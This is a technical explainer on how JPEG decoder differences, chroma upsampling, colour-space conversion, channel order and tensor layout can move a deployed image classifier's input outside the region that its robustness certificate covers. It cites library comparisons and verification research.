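# Image decoding, colour channel order and tensor layout mismatches between verified and deployed vision networks

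## What does a certificate cover, and what happens to an image before the network sees it?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which receive the picture as a tensor, an array of numbers with several axes. The network computes one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Small changes to the numbers in the tensor, often too small for a person to see, can change the answer. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

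A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input within stated limits alters the network's prediction. It covers a set of tensors, usually all those close to one reference tensor. A deployed system starts with the bytes of a JPEG or PNG file, or with a buffer from a camera, and its own code turns those bytes into a tensor. Compared with the code that prepared the reference tensor, this code may decode the file to slightly different pixels, swap red and blue, or put the axes in another order. The proof remains valid, but the network may be running on an input outside the set that the proof covers.

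### The certified region

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the verification problem for a network f, a reference tensor x0 and a radius r. The certificate holds if

for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ r, f gives x the same class as x0.

The tensors x that meet the condition form the certified region. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses a slightly stricter version, in which the class must also be the correct one. In this formulation, the verifier, the program that looks for the proof, must find the smallest gap between the score of the correct class and the score of any other class, anywhere in the region. If that gap is above zero, the certificate holds. Computing the gap exactly is NP-hard and can take impractically long, so many verifiers instead compute a number that is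 guaranteed to lie below it. If that number is positive, the true gap is too, and the certificate holds.

The distance ‖x − x0‖ is commonly measured in two ways. The largest-change distance, or L-infinity, is the biggest difference between the two tensors in any single value. The Euclidean distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all values. Both depend on the scale of the pixel values. Image files usually store each colour value as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255, and researchers normally rescale these to run from 0 to 1, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) does for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs. One step of the 8-bit scale, called a level here, then equals 1/255, or about 0.004.

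Whether a change counts as small depends heavily on the choice of distance. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image rises by one level, the largest-change distance is 1/255, the smallest nonzero value possible for 8-bit data. The Euclidean distance adds up over 150,528 values to about 1.52. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same shift gives a Euclidean distance of 0.22. If instead a single value changes by 100 levels, both distances are 0.39, which is fifty times a largest-change radius of 2/255 but within a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

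For the largest-change distance, radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 are all in current use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark built from networks that its proposer trained specifically to be certifiable. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier can certify:

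| Images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

The images are small (TinyImageNet's are 64 by 64 pixels), and so are the certified regions. At 1/255, changing one colour value of one pixel by two levels moves the image outside the region.

Euclidean certificates mostly come from randomized smoothing. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, summarise the method. Start with any classifier, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, and return the label that comes up most often. If that label comes up with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

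R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires one label to win about 97.7% of the noisy copies. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure runs 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies and takes a lower confidence bound. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it belongs to the smoothed classifier, not to the network underneath. (In what follows, f stands for whichever of the two the certificate is about.) A radius of 0.5 remains a usual reporting point, towards the low end of the range: *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives a certified accuracy of 61.9% at 0.5 on chest X-rays, and on CIFAR-10 44.3% at 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0.

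### From file to tensor

Take one photograph, stored as a JPEG. Before a network can classify it, some program has to do roughly the following.

1. Parse the file: read the headers to find the format, the dimensions, the compression tables and any metadata, such as a colour profile.
2. Decode: turn the compressed data back into arrays of samples, a step in which two correct JPEG decoders can round differently.
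3. Convert colour: compute red, green and blue from the brightness and colour-difference components that most JPEGs store.
4. Order the channels: place the three colours in the sequence the network expects, RGB or BGR.
5. Convert to floating point: turn each 8-bit integer into a fraction, normally by dividing by 255.
6. Normalise: subtract a fixed mean from each channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation.
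7. Arrange the axes: lay the values out as batch, channel, height, width (NCHW) or as batch, height, width, channel (NHWC).

Real programs merge some of these steps and reorder others. A camera app may not use JPEG at all. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes an Android classifier that takes a byte array straight from the camera, extracts the RGB values, converts them to the expected numerical format and copies them into the input tensor. Cameras often deliver brightness and colour-difference values too, so the app does the colour conversion.

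The correct details of each step depend on the network. *MLModelScope* (Dakkak, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives them in a text file for Inception-v3, a well-known classifier: decode to RGB in NHWC layout, subtract 127.5 from every value, and divide by 127.5. This maps the pixel range onto −1 to 1, so a white pixel becomes 1 in every channel. An older version of PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation for a widely used library of pretrained networks, specifies RGB in channel-first order, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and then normalised with means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The red value of a white pixel then becomes about 2.25.

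Normalisation also stretches distances. Dividing by 0.229 turns a one-level change in the red channel from about 0.004 into about 0.017, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the step at which it applies. The simplest convention is to measure radii on the 0-to-1 scale and count normalisation as the first layer of f. Normalisation is a fixed shift and scaling of each channel, so counting it as a layer does not change what the network computes.

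### Two pipelines and one proof

Let b be the bytes of the file or camera buffer. Let P be the reference pipeline, the preprocessing code that produced the certified input, and let Q be the serving pipeline, the code that feeds the network in use. They turn b into the tensors P(b) and Q(b). The certificate concerns the network f near P(b), but the system computes f(Q(b)).

The proof carries over if the two tensors are identical, and also if they are merely close enough:

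‖Q(b) − P(b)‖ ≤ r.

Even then, the mismatch weakens the guarantee. If the two tensors lie a distance d apart, the certificate protects Q(b) only against further changes of up to r − d, because an attacker who starts from Q(b) may already be part of the way to the edge. Beyond r, the network may well return the same class, and often will, but nobody has proved it. This applies even just outside the boundary. The organisers of the verification competition used to accept counterexamples (inputs that break a claimed property) slightly outside the specified region. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers dropped this allowance for inputs in 2026, arguing that a larger region is a different verification problem.

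A system can avoid part of this by certifying each input as it arrives. Lin and colleagues aim to do this with a method fast enough for small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The reference tensor is then Q(b) itself, so a valid certificate for it applies to what the network receives. But certified accuracy measured on tensors from P does not automatically hold for tensors from Q, and a network can be provably stable around an input whose red and blue channels are swapped.

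### Why the pipelines differ, and why nobody notices

P and Q are usually not the same code. Image handling usually exists in at least three versions, because training, verification and serving are separate jobs with separate tools. The training version is written in a framework such as PyTorch, where it can take only a few lines. In the example in PyTorch's later documentation, one call decodes the file and one more line does everything else.

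Verification tends to start from an exported copy of the network. In the competition, a problem instance consists of a network in ONNX (a common exchange format), a specification of allowed inputs and required outputs, and a time limit. It contains no image file, because the image has already been converted to numbers. For one traffic-sign benchmark, the proposers picked three test images for each of three networks and generated a specification file for each image at each of five radii, 45 files in all. The code that read those images is the reference pipeline, but the finished files need not identify it. The radii are 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which make sense only for pixels left on a 0 to 255 scale, so even the scaling convention varies within one competition.

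Serving code often runs in a different language and on different hardware from the training code. Qiu and colleagues point out that app developers have to write new code that reproduces the training pipeline exactly, and that they have no easy way to check the result. Some preprocessing steps happen inside the training framework, and the model's author may not know about them to pass them on. Copying the preprocessing from a similar network is also risky. According to PyTorch's documentation, there is no standard way to preprocess images for its models, and the right method can vary between model families, variants and even versions of the weights. A team can therefore create a mismatch by installing new weights without changing its serving code.

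Errors of this kind rarely stop the program. A network's input check, if it has one, covers the type of the numbers and the shape of the array. Pixels from a different decoder, or with red and blue swapped, have the same type, range and shape as before. A wrong axis order often changes the shape, and the software may then reject the input, but the error can also go undetected, for example when a program reshapes the array to fit. Qiu and colleagues list three popular families of networks with incompatible input formats: MobileNet takes RGB from −1 to 1, VGG takes BGR, and DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. Giving one network input meant for another raises no run-time error. If a network designed for values from −1 to 1 receives values from 0 to 1, the input is in effect a washed-out photograph, and recognition seems to work, but less well.

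Testing on a handful of pictures may not reveal a mismatch either. Dakkak and colleagues use the term "silent errors" for discrepancies that leave most answers right but make a few wrong. A developer who gets sensible labels for ten test images has little reason to look further.

### What has to be trusted

Every proof about software relies on a trusted computing base, the components that must work as assumed for the conclusion to hold. For a claim about tensors, that base includes the verifier and the description of the network. A claim about photographs also depends on the file parser, the decoder, the colour conversion and the code that orders channels and axes, because an error in any of them can move the input out of the certified region while the proof remains valid.

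*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for machine-learning verification in general. It notes that guarantees can depend on unstated conventions about tensor layout and preprocessing, and that mistakes there can change the property the verifier checks while everything still looks compatible. A certificate for the wrong batch axis, it says, "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation." The paper's system, built on the proof assistant Lean, either checks an outside tool's output or records a named assumption about it. By that standard, a certificate for a deployed classifier should carry the assumption that Q(b) lies within r of P(b). It should also carry an assumption about the network's own arithmetic, since Szász and colleagues show that rounding and the order of operations can make the deployed network differ from the verified one.

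The verification competition already keeps this kind of record for the network. To judge counterexamples, its organisers fix the exact versions of Python, ONNX and the program that runs the network. An equivalent record for the image would name the decoder and its version, the colour conversion, the channel order, the scaling and the axis order.

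## Why can two correct JPEG decoders return different pixels?

Two correct JPEG decoders can produce different tensors for a network because the JPEG standard does not determine every pixel. All correct decoders unpack the same numbers from a file, then compute samples from them, enlarge the colour information to full size and convert the result to RGB. The standard allows small errors in computing the samples and has no rule for the enlargement or the conversion.

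The JPEG standard is the International Telecommunication Union's *Information technology* (1992), known as T.81. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1995), or T.83, specifies the tests for a compliant decoder. Many programs decode JPEGs with libjpeg, a C library from the Independent JPEG Group, or with libjpeg-turbo, a faster library derived from it.

### Where all decoders agree

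A JPEG encoder splits each component of the picture (brightness and two colour components, in most files) into blocks of 8 by 8 samples. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest integer. This rounding, called quantisation, permanently discards detail. The encoder then uses entropy coding to pack the integers into a compact stream of bits.

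A decoder starts by unpacking the bits. ITU defines entropy decoding as lossless, so every correct decoder recovers the same integers. It then multiplies each integer Sq by the step size Q, which it reads from the file:

R = Sq × Q.

Correct decoders get the same result from dequantisation because it multiplies integers, so nothing needs rounding. The formula for this step is binding in T.81, but the formula for the next step, the inverse DCT, is given for information only. *Know Your Library*, by Beneš, Hofer and Böhme, compared fourteen versions of libjpeg and libjpeg-turbo and found no differences in the coefficients they read from a file; all the decoding differences it found arose later.

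### The inverse DCT

The inverse DCT turns the 64 coefficients of a block back into 64 samples. For the sample in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 7, the ideal value is

s(x, y) = ¼ · Σᵤ Σᵥ C(u) · C(v) · R(u, v) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where u and v also run from 0 to 7, C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The decoder adds 128 to the result, because the encoder subtracted 128 at the start, and clamps anything below 0 or above 255 to the nearer limit. To store the sample in 8 bits, it also has to round.

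Most of the cosines are irrational numbers. T.81 states that its equations contain terms that "cannot be represented with perfect accuracy by any real implementation", and it requires a decoder only to work "with appropriate accuracy". Decoders can disagree even on a block that needs no cosines. In a flat block, only R(0, 0) differs from zero, and the formula reduces to R(0, 0)/8 for every sample. If the file holds the integer 3 and the step size is 12, R(0, 0) is 36 and every sample should be 4.5 + 128 = 132.5. A decoder that rounds halves up stores 133, while one that rounds halves to the nearest even number stores 132, so all 64 samples differ by one level.

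libjpeg has three versions of the inverse DCT, and a program can choose among them:

- *islow*, the slow integer version, approximates the cosine terms with integers and keeps many digits.
- *ifast*, the fast integer version, keeps fewer digits to save time.
- *float* does the arithmetic in floating point.

All three use shortcuts that reduce the number of multiplications but require constants such as √2 · cos(6π/16), which is about 0.541196. Integer code stores each constant as a whole number divided by a power of two. With 13 binary digits after the point, the closest value is 4,433/8,192, or about 0.54114. With 8 binary digits, it is 139/256, or about 0.54297, and the error is about thirty times larger. These errors carry through several additions and multiplications before the decoder rounds the sample, and sometimes they change the integer it rounds to.

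Beneš and colleagues decoded 1,000 grey JPEGs with each version of the inverse DCT in the same release of libjpeg. They compared the outputs by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure in which higher values mean greater similarity. The median was 51.3 decibels between *islow* and *ifast* and 58.4 between *islow* and *float*, equivalent to root-mean-square differences of about 0.69 and 0.31 levels. If no sample were off by more than one level, roughly half of the samples would differ in the first comparison and a tenth in the second. But PSNR is based on an average over the image, so it sets no useful limit on the largest difference in a single pixel. In both comparisons, 997 of the 1,000 images changed somewhere.

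### What the compliance test covers

ISO/IEC defines "appropriate accuracy" in practice through a test based on a reference decoder that computes the inverse DCT in 64-bit floating point. The decoder's output goes through a forward DCT and a quantiser, and the resulting integers, rather than the pixels, serve as the standard of comparison. The strictness of the test therefore depends on the quantiser's step sizes, and T.83 notes that coarser quantisation tables make it easier to pass. The general-purpose test uses tables that require moderate accuracy, which T.83 considers good enough for many applications. An industry that needs more accuracy can define a stricter test with finer tables.

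This procedure can easily miss a small error. If a decoder made every sample in a block one level too bright, the coefficient for the block's average brightness would rise by 8. With a step size of 20, that is 0.4 of a step, which rounding will usually remove. The test protects image quality, as intended, but does not establish that two compliant decoders return the same integers.

The reference decoder also stops after entropy decoding, dequantisation and the inverse DCT, so its data cannot be used to test how well a program enlarges colour components. T.81 likewise leaves the colour space, and the position of colour samples relative to brightness samples, to each application.

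JPEG Club's *Does the JPEG Library 9-10 of IJG conform to the respective ITU/ISO* disputes this reading of compliance. The page, which sides with the Independent JPEG Group and calls libjpeg-turbo "fake", argues that a program conforms only if its source code traces every approximate constant back to the exact formula, and that only the Group's own recent releases do this. But it also acknowledges that, for the DCT, the missing derivation has no effect on the compiled program. T.83 tests output, which is what matters to a network. ISO/IEC (2023) lists two official reference programs and reports that the software meets the decoder requirements of T.83. JPEG Club also points out that the libraries published as reference software use different approximations in their colour conversion, so even official reference programs need not match pixel for pixel.

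### Colour at reduced resolution

Most colour JPEGs have a brightness component (Y) and two colour-difference components, one high where the picture is bluish (Cb) and one high where it is reddish (Cr). People see changes in brightness more sharply than changes in colour, so encoders usually store Cb and Cr at a lower resolution. In the most common arrangement, 4:2:0, each two-by-two block of pixels has four Y samples but only one Cb and one Cr sample. An 800 by 600 photograph then has colour components of 400 by 300, and the file describes 1.5 samples per pixel instead of three.

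The decoder has to fill in the missing colour samples, an operation called chroma upsampling. It can do so in several ways.

The simplest method, called a box filter, copies one colour sample to all four pixels. According to libjpeg-turbo's *jdsample.c*, this tends to introduce visible artefacts, because colours change in steps two pixels wide.

The triangle filter, which libjpeg calls "fancy" upsampling, treats each colour sample as sitting at the centre of the pixels it covers and interpolates linearly between neighbouring centres. Along one row, a pixel takes ¾ of the nearest colour sample and ¼ of the next nearest. In two dimensions the weights multiply, so a pixel takes 9/16 of the nearest sample, 3/16 of each of two neighbours, and 1/16 of the diagonal one. libjpeg-turbo uses this filter unless a program switches it off (Tao, *JPEG Chroma Upsampling*).

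**DCT scaling.** Since version 7, the Independent JPEG Group's libjpeg has enlarged colour inside the inverse DCT. Beneš and colleagues describe the method as filling in the missing high-frequency coefficients with zeros. For 4:2:0, the decoder in effect places the 64 coefficients of a colour block in the low-frequency corner of a 16 by 16 grid, sets the rest to zero, and runs a 16-point inverse DCT in each direction, which produces 16 by 16 samples directly. It enlarges each block without using neighbouring blocks, whereas the triangle filter blends across block boundaries.

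The correct weights also depend on where the colour samples sit. The weights ¾ and ¼ are right if each sample sits midway between two pixels. If it sits on the left pixel of each pair, as in some video formats, linear interpolation gives that pixel the sample's exact value and gives the right pixel the average of the two nearest samples. T.81 doesn't specify the position, so a decoder has to assume one or get it from another source.

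The upsampling filter can depend on the file as well as on the program's settings. Even with "fancy" upsampling switched on, libjpeg-turbo copies colour samples for less common ratios, such as one colour sample for every four pixels in a row. It also copies them in the usual 4:2:0 and 4:2:2 formats when the colour component is no more than two samples wide.

Rounding adds another small difference. If two neighbouring colour samples are 100 and 102, the weighted average nearest the first is 100.5. libjpeg-turbo rounds such halves down at one pixel and up at the next, because always rounding up would make that colour component slightly too high on average. A decoder that uses the same weights but a different rounding rule can produce a value one level away. According to Beneš and colleagues, image-forensics researchers have found that integer rounding in two of these libraries causes a characteristic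 pattern, which they named "chroma wrinkles".

Separately written decoders can still produce identical pixels if they are designed to. Tao reports that Wuffs, another decoding library, exactly matches libjpeg-turbo's output in its default configuration. The Rust decoder zune-jpeg's *upsampler.rs* (2023) also uses the ¾ and ¼ weights, but decoders that share a filter can still round differently.

### Shortcuts and smoothing

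Copying is faster because the decoder can calculate how a group of pixels' shared colour samples contribute to red, green and blue once, then add the result to each pixel's brightness. The comments in Independent JPEG Group's *jdmerge.c* describe this combination of copying and colour conversion, called merged upsampling. In libjpeg-turbo's benchmarks, it made decoding up to 15–20% faster for files with reduced colour resolution. It also lowers image quality, which may or may not be noticeable, depending on the image. A serving team that decodes millions of pictures has a reason to switch it on, perhaps without knowing that the training code used the triangle filter.

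Decoders can also return different pixels for progressive JPEGs, which store their coefficients in several passes so that a viewer can show a rough picture early and refine it later. While coefficients are still incomplete, libjpeg can estimate some of the missing ones from neighbouring blocks to hide the block edges. Two decoders that handle this smoothing differently can disagree on a file that was cut short or that one of them reads too early. Version 3.0.1 of libjpeg-turbo changed the smoothing code to correct small errors in edge blocks, which affected progressive images exactly two blocks wide and those with vertically reduced colour resolution. The release notes describe the errors as mathematical but not necessarily perceptible, though a network receives them even when a person can't see them.

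### From YCbCr to RGB

Once all three components have the same size, the decoder converts each pixel to red, green and blue. The formulas come from a separate specification, the JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF). It defines brightness as

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B,

and Cr as the difference R − Y, divided by 1.402 and shifted up by 128. The divisor, which is 2 × (1 − 0.299), keeps the result within the 8-bit range. Cb is the corresponding difference for blue, B − Y, with a divisor of 2 × (1 − 0.114) = 1.772. Solving for the three colours gives the decoder's formulas:

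R = Y + 1.402 (Cr − 128)

G = Y − 0.344 (Cb − 128) − 0.714 (Cr − 128)

B = Y + 1.772 (Cb − 128)

The decoder rounds each result and clips it to the range from 0 to 255.

The number of digits in the colour-conversion constants matters little. JPEG Club compares an encoder that uses 0.16874 for one of the weights in the Cb formula with one that uses 0.168735892. Over the whole 8-bit range, the two products differ by at most about a thousandth of a level, so the stored integer changes only when the exact value is very close to halfway between two integers. This does happen in practice. The Independent JPEG Group had to rebuild its test images when it refined its colour conversion in version 9a.

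The conversion from YCbCr to RGB magnifies earlier errors. If two decoders differ by one level in Cb, they differ by about 1.8 levels in blue, and if they also differ by one level in Y, the gap in blue can reach 2.8 levels before rounding. This helps explain why the choice of inverse DCT affects colour images more than grey ones. For colour photographs, Beneš and colleagues found a median PSNR of 46.1 decibels between *islow* and *ifast*, or a root-mean-square difference of about 1.3 levels, nearly twice the figure for grey images. Between *islow* and *float*, the median was 55.1 decibels, or about 0.45 levels.

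### A red edge

Upsampling can change a pixel's values much more. Suppose a photograph has a grey area on the left that meets a red area on the right along a vertical line. Brightness (Y) is 100 and Cb is 128 on both sides, while Cr jumps from 128 in the grey area to 208 in the red. The RGB values are then (100, 100, 100) on the grey side and (212, 43, 100) on the red side.

With copying, the last pixel on the grey side has a Cr of 128 and the first on the red side has 208. The triangle filter mixes in a quarter of the sample across the edge, so the two pixels get

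¾ × 128 + ¼ × 208 = 148 and ¾ × 208 + ¼ × 128 = 188.

Both Cr values differ by 20 from those that copying gives. Red therefore changes by 1.402 × 20, or about 28 levels (0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale), and green changes by 0.714 × 20, or about 14 levels, in the opposite direction. Blue does not change because it does not depend on Cr.

DCT scaling gives yet another result. The table lists the two pixels on each side of the edge, from left to right, assuming that the edge falls in the middle of a colour block and that compression has preserved it perfectly.

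| Method | Cr | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 128, 128, 208, 208 | 100, 100, 212, 212 |
| Triangle filter | 128, 148, 188, 208 | 100, 128, 184, 212 |
| DCT scaling | 118, 146, 190, 218 | 86, 125, 187, 226 |

Next to the edge, DCT scaling gives a red value within 3 levels of the triangle filter's. One pixel further out, it overshoots by 14 levels, because a limited set of smooth waves cannot follow a sharp step without rippling. If the edge falls on a block boundary, each block is flat, so there is no ripple and DCT scaling gives the same result as copying. The triangle filter still blends across the edge, so it then differs from both DCT scaling and copying by 28 levels.

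The size of these differences depends on the picture. In an area of uniform colour, all the methods agree apart from rounding. At a colour edge, the gap grows in proportion to the jump, and it is larger at blue edges than at red ones because a difference of 20 in Cb changes blue by 35 levels. Small coloured details produce even larger gaps. If a single Cr sample of 208 is surrounded by samples of 128, the triangle filter keeps only 9/16 of its excess, which lowers red by 49 levels compared with copying. A distant brake light or the thin rim of a traffic sign could produce this pattern.

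Clipping sometimes hides part of the difference. If Y is 200 instead of 100, red in the first pixel on the red side comes to 312 with copying and 284 with the triangle filter, so both decoders store 255. Green still differs by 14 levels in that pixel, and red differs by 28 on the grey side of the edge, where nothing clips. By comparison, the certificates described earlier often allow changes of only 1 to 8 levels in any single value.

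### Why grey images mostly escape

A grey JPEG usually contains only Y. The decoder doesn't have to enlarge colour components or convert colours, so only the inverse DCT and its rounding can produce different results. Beneš and colleagues found that all the libjpeg versions they tested decoded grey images identically at the default settings. Deliberately changing the inverse DCT can still alter the output. For example, switching from *islow* to *ifast* altered nearly every grey image in the comparison described above.

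A grey picture saved as a colour JPEG is almost as safe. If Cb and Cr are 128 everywhere, all of the upsampling methods return 128, and the conversion formulas give R = G = B = Y. If the picture has a slight tint, as a scan of yellowed paper does, the decoders' outputs can differ, but only slightly, because the colour differences within the picture are small.

### Video-style buffers

Camera and video buffers often hold raw samples in a format that programmers loosely call YUV, where U and V mean Cb and Cr. A common variant, NV12, stores all the Y samples first, then alternating Cb and Cr samples at half resolution in both directions. A 224 by 224 image therefore takes 50,176 bytes for Y followed by 25,088 bytes for colour. Converting it to RGB involves the same upsampling problem as decoding a 4:2:0 JPEG. NV21 has the same layout but stores Cr before Cb. Reading one format as the other turns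 the red from the earlier example, (212, 43, 100), into the blue (100, 72, 242).

The receiving code also needs to know the range of the values. JFIF uses the full range, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Video commonly uses a limited range, in which Y runs from 16 to 235 and the colour components from 16 to 240. The correct conversion for limited-range brightness is

Y(full) = (Y − 16) × 255/219.

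If a program skips this step, black comes out as 16 and white as 235, and the picture looks slightly washed out. The opposite mistake, expanding a buffer that already has full range, turns everything below 16 black and everything above 235 white. Grey images are affected too, because the error is in the brightness. The error also affects whole areas of the picture, whereas an upsampling difference is concentrated at colour edges.

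The remaining choice concerns the weights in the brightness formula. The values 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 come from BT.601, a standard for conventional television that JFIF also follows. High-definition video normally uses BT.709, with weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. For full-range samples, its conversion formulas are

R = Y + 1.575 (Cr − 128)

G = Y − 0.187 (Cb − 128) − 0.468 (Cr − 128)

B = Y + 1.856 (Cb − 128)

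A pixel with Y = 100, Cb = 128 and Cr = 208 becomes (212, 43, 100) under BT.601 and (226, 63, 100) under BT.709. Red differs by 14 levels and green by 20 across the entire red area. Neutral greys stay the same because their Cb and Cr are both 128. A raw buffer doesn't record the range or the weights, so they have to reach the conversion code separately. If they get lost, the code uses whatever its programmer assumed.

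## Which decoder does a pipeline actually run, and when does it change?

Few teams choose an inverse DCT or an upsampling filter. They call an image-loading function from a Python package, which passes the file to a JPEG library that may come with the package or with the operating system. Two programs with identical loading code can therefore run different decoders, and a program can switch decoders when someone updates a package or moves the job to another machine.

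### Differences within the libjpeg family

Beneš and colleagues measured how much the library version affects decoded pixels. They tested thirteen releases of libjpeg, from 6b (1998) to 9e (2022), and libjpeg-turbo 2.1.0 (2021). They took 1,000 colour and 1,000 grey photographs from two collections of never-compressed images, compressed each with one fixed version, and decoded the resulting file with all fourteen. A difference in even one pixel value counted as a mismatch. The default settings were a quality of 75 out of 100, 4:2:0 chroma subsampling, the *islow* inverse DCT and "fancy" upsampling.

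At these settings, the fourteen decoders produced three different outputs for colour images. libjpeg 6b and libjpeg-turbo gave one result, libjpeg 7 to 9 gave another, and 9a to 9e gave a third. The study reports the size of the differences as PSNR. For 8-bit images,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE),

where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between the two images, in levels. An RMSE of one level gives about 48 decibels, and each halving of the RMSE adds about 6.

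| Versions compared | Colour images that differ, of 1,000 | PSNR, 5th percentile | PSNR, median | PSNR, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6b and turbo against 7 to 9 | 990 | 39.61 dB | 49.00 dB | 59.45 dB |
| 6b and turbo against 9a to 9e | 990 | 39.61 dB | 49.00 dB | 59.45 dB |
| 7 to 9 against 9a to 9e | 267 | 81.29 dB | 90.28 dB | 101.07 dB |

The first two rows agree to two decimal places but are not exactly equal. Their median of 49 decibels corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.9 levels, and their 5th percentile to about 2.7 levels, a difference that the authors think can become visible. The differences in the last row are tiny. A value of 90.28 decibels would result if about 12 of the 196,608 values in a colour image (256 by 256 pixels in three colours) changed by one level. The refined colour conversion in version 9a would produce occasional rounding changes of this kind.

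The large gap comes from chroma upsampling. When Beneš and colleagues stored colour at full resolution, or set the decoders to copy colour samples, libjpeg versions 6b to 9 and libjpeg-turbo all returned the same pixels. This fits the switch to DCT scaling in version 7. A team could therefore compare two decoders on files with full-resolution colour, find almost no difference, and still get different tensors from ordinary photographs.

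Changing the library version altered the worst-affected colour images more than switching the inverse DCT between *islow* and *ifast*, probably because those images contain many sharp colour edges. The 5th percentile was 39.61 decibels between versions and 45.38 between the two inverse DCTs, where lower values mean larger changes. The median image changed slightly more with the inverse DCT.

Other settings increased the number of distinct outputs from the fourteen decoders, to four with *ifast* and six with *float*. Grey images, which decode identically at the default settings, produced two outputs with *ifast* and three with *float*. libjpeg-turbo and 6b produced different outputs for 4:4:0, a less common colour format that halves the colour resolution only vertically, because libjpeg-turbo has an optimised upsampling routine for it. Some factors that seemed likely to matter did not change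 which versions agreed: compression quality from 50 to 100, image dimensions that are not multiples of 8, and large areas of pure black or white.

Encoding also changed between versions. For 995 of the 1,000 colour images, libjpeg 6b and versions 7 to 9d wrote at least one different coefficient into the file. If a service re-saves uploaded photographs before classifying them, the pixels its network receives therefore depend on the encoder as well as the decoder.

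### Processors and newer releases

libjpeg-turbo gets its speed from vector instructions, which process several values at once, and it has separate code for each processor family. Beneš and colleagues ran their experiments on an AMD laptop processor with the x86 design and on Apple's Arm-based M1, and the outputs were identical. They also checked that the vector code was in use by confirming that libjpeg-turbo ran significantly faster than 6b.

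This agreement does not necessarily hold on other processors. According to libjpeg-turbo's release notes, the developers had to disable some of its vector code for MIPS processors because long-standing bugs in it could cause accuracy problems. They never had a MIPS machine to test on. The 3.2 beta removes the MIPS code and adds code for RISC-V processors that covers colour conversion, upsampling and the integer inverse DCT.

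The study is also several years old, and since then the Independent JPEG Group's libjpeg has reached version 10 and libjpeg-turbo has reached 3.2. An older description of libjpeg-turbo as "mathematically compatible" with libjpeg 6b matches the grouping in the study. According to the same description, libjpeg-turbo can also imitate the programming interface of libjpeg 7 or 8. A program built for "libjpeg 8" may therefore be running libjpeg-turbo, and the interface number alone does not establish which pixels it will produce.

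### A classifier that depended on the version

A change of libjpeg version can sharply raise the error rate of a classifier that relies on very fine detail. In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme trained detectors to tell ordinary photographs from ones with hidden messages. They used 10,000 colour images, three quarters of them for training. A detector trained with libjpeg 7 made errors about 30% of the time when the test images also went through version 7. When the test images went through version 6b instead, its error rate rose to about 50%, no better than guessing.

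The opposite change was harder to notice because it barely affected overall accuracy. A detector trained with version 6b had an error rate of about 29% whether its test images went through version 6b or version 7. But with version 7, false alarms rose from 29% to 44% and missed messages fell from 29% to 13%.

An object classifier should be far less sensitive than these detectors, which have to find the very slight changes that a hidden message makes to an image. The detectors also cropped and recompressed each image with the chosen library, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of decoding. It does show that changing the library version can be enough to break a trained model.

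### What common packages use

The table covers several widely used packages: Pillow, a general imaging package for Python; OpenCV, a computer-vision library; torchvision and TorchCodec, which belong to the PyTorch project; TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework; and DALI, NVIDIA's library for loading training data. Its information comes from Pillow's release notes, PyTorch's *decode_jpeg*, TensorFlow's *tf.io.decode_jpeg*, NVIDIA's documentation and, for OpenCV, a user forum thread, *OpenCV reads image differently based on installation (pip vs conda)*.

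| Software | JPEG decoder | Settings or conditions that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow | libjpeg-turbo, version 3.1.3 as of Pillow 12.1.0 | Someone who builds Pillow from source can use another library |
| OpenCV | libjpeg-turbo from pip; libjpeg from conda at the time of the thread | Depends on who built the package |
| torchvision, on a CPU | libjpeg-turbo since version 0.16 | PyTorch deprecated it in 0.29 |
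| torchvision, on an NVIDIA GPU | nvJPEG, NVIDIA's own JPEG library | The `device` argument selects it |
| TorchCodec | Not given in PyTorch's deprecation notice | Replaces torchvision's decoders from TorchCodec 0.16 |
| TensorFlow, `decode_jpeg` | An internal JPEG library | "Fancy" upsampling on; inverse DCT "system-specific" |
| DALI, `cpu` backend | libjpeg-turbo | Fast inverse DCT off |
| DALI, `mixed` backend | A GPU or dedicated hardware decoder, with a CPU decoder for some files | Upsampling differs from the CPU's unless the user sets an option |

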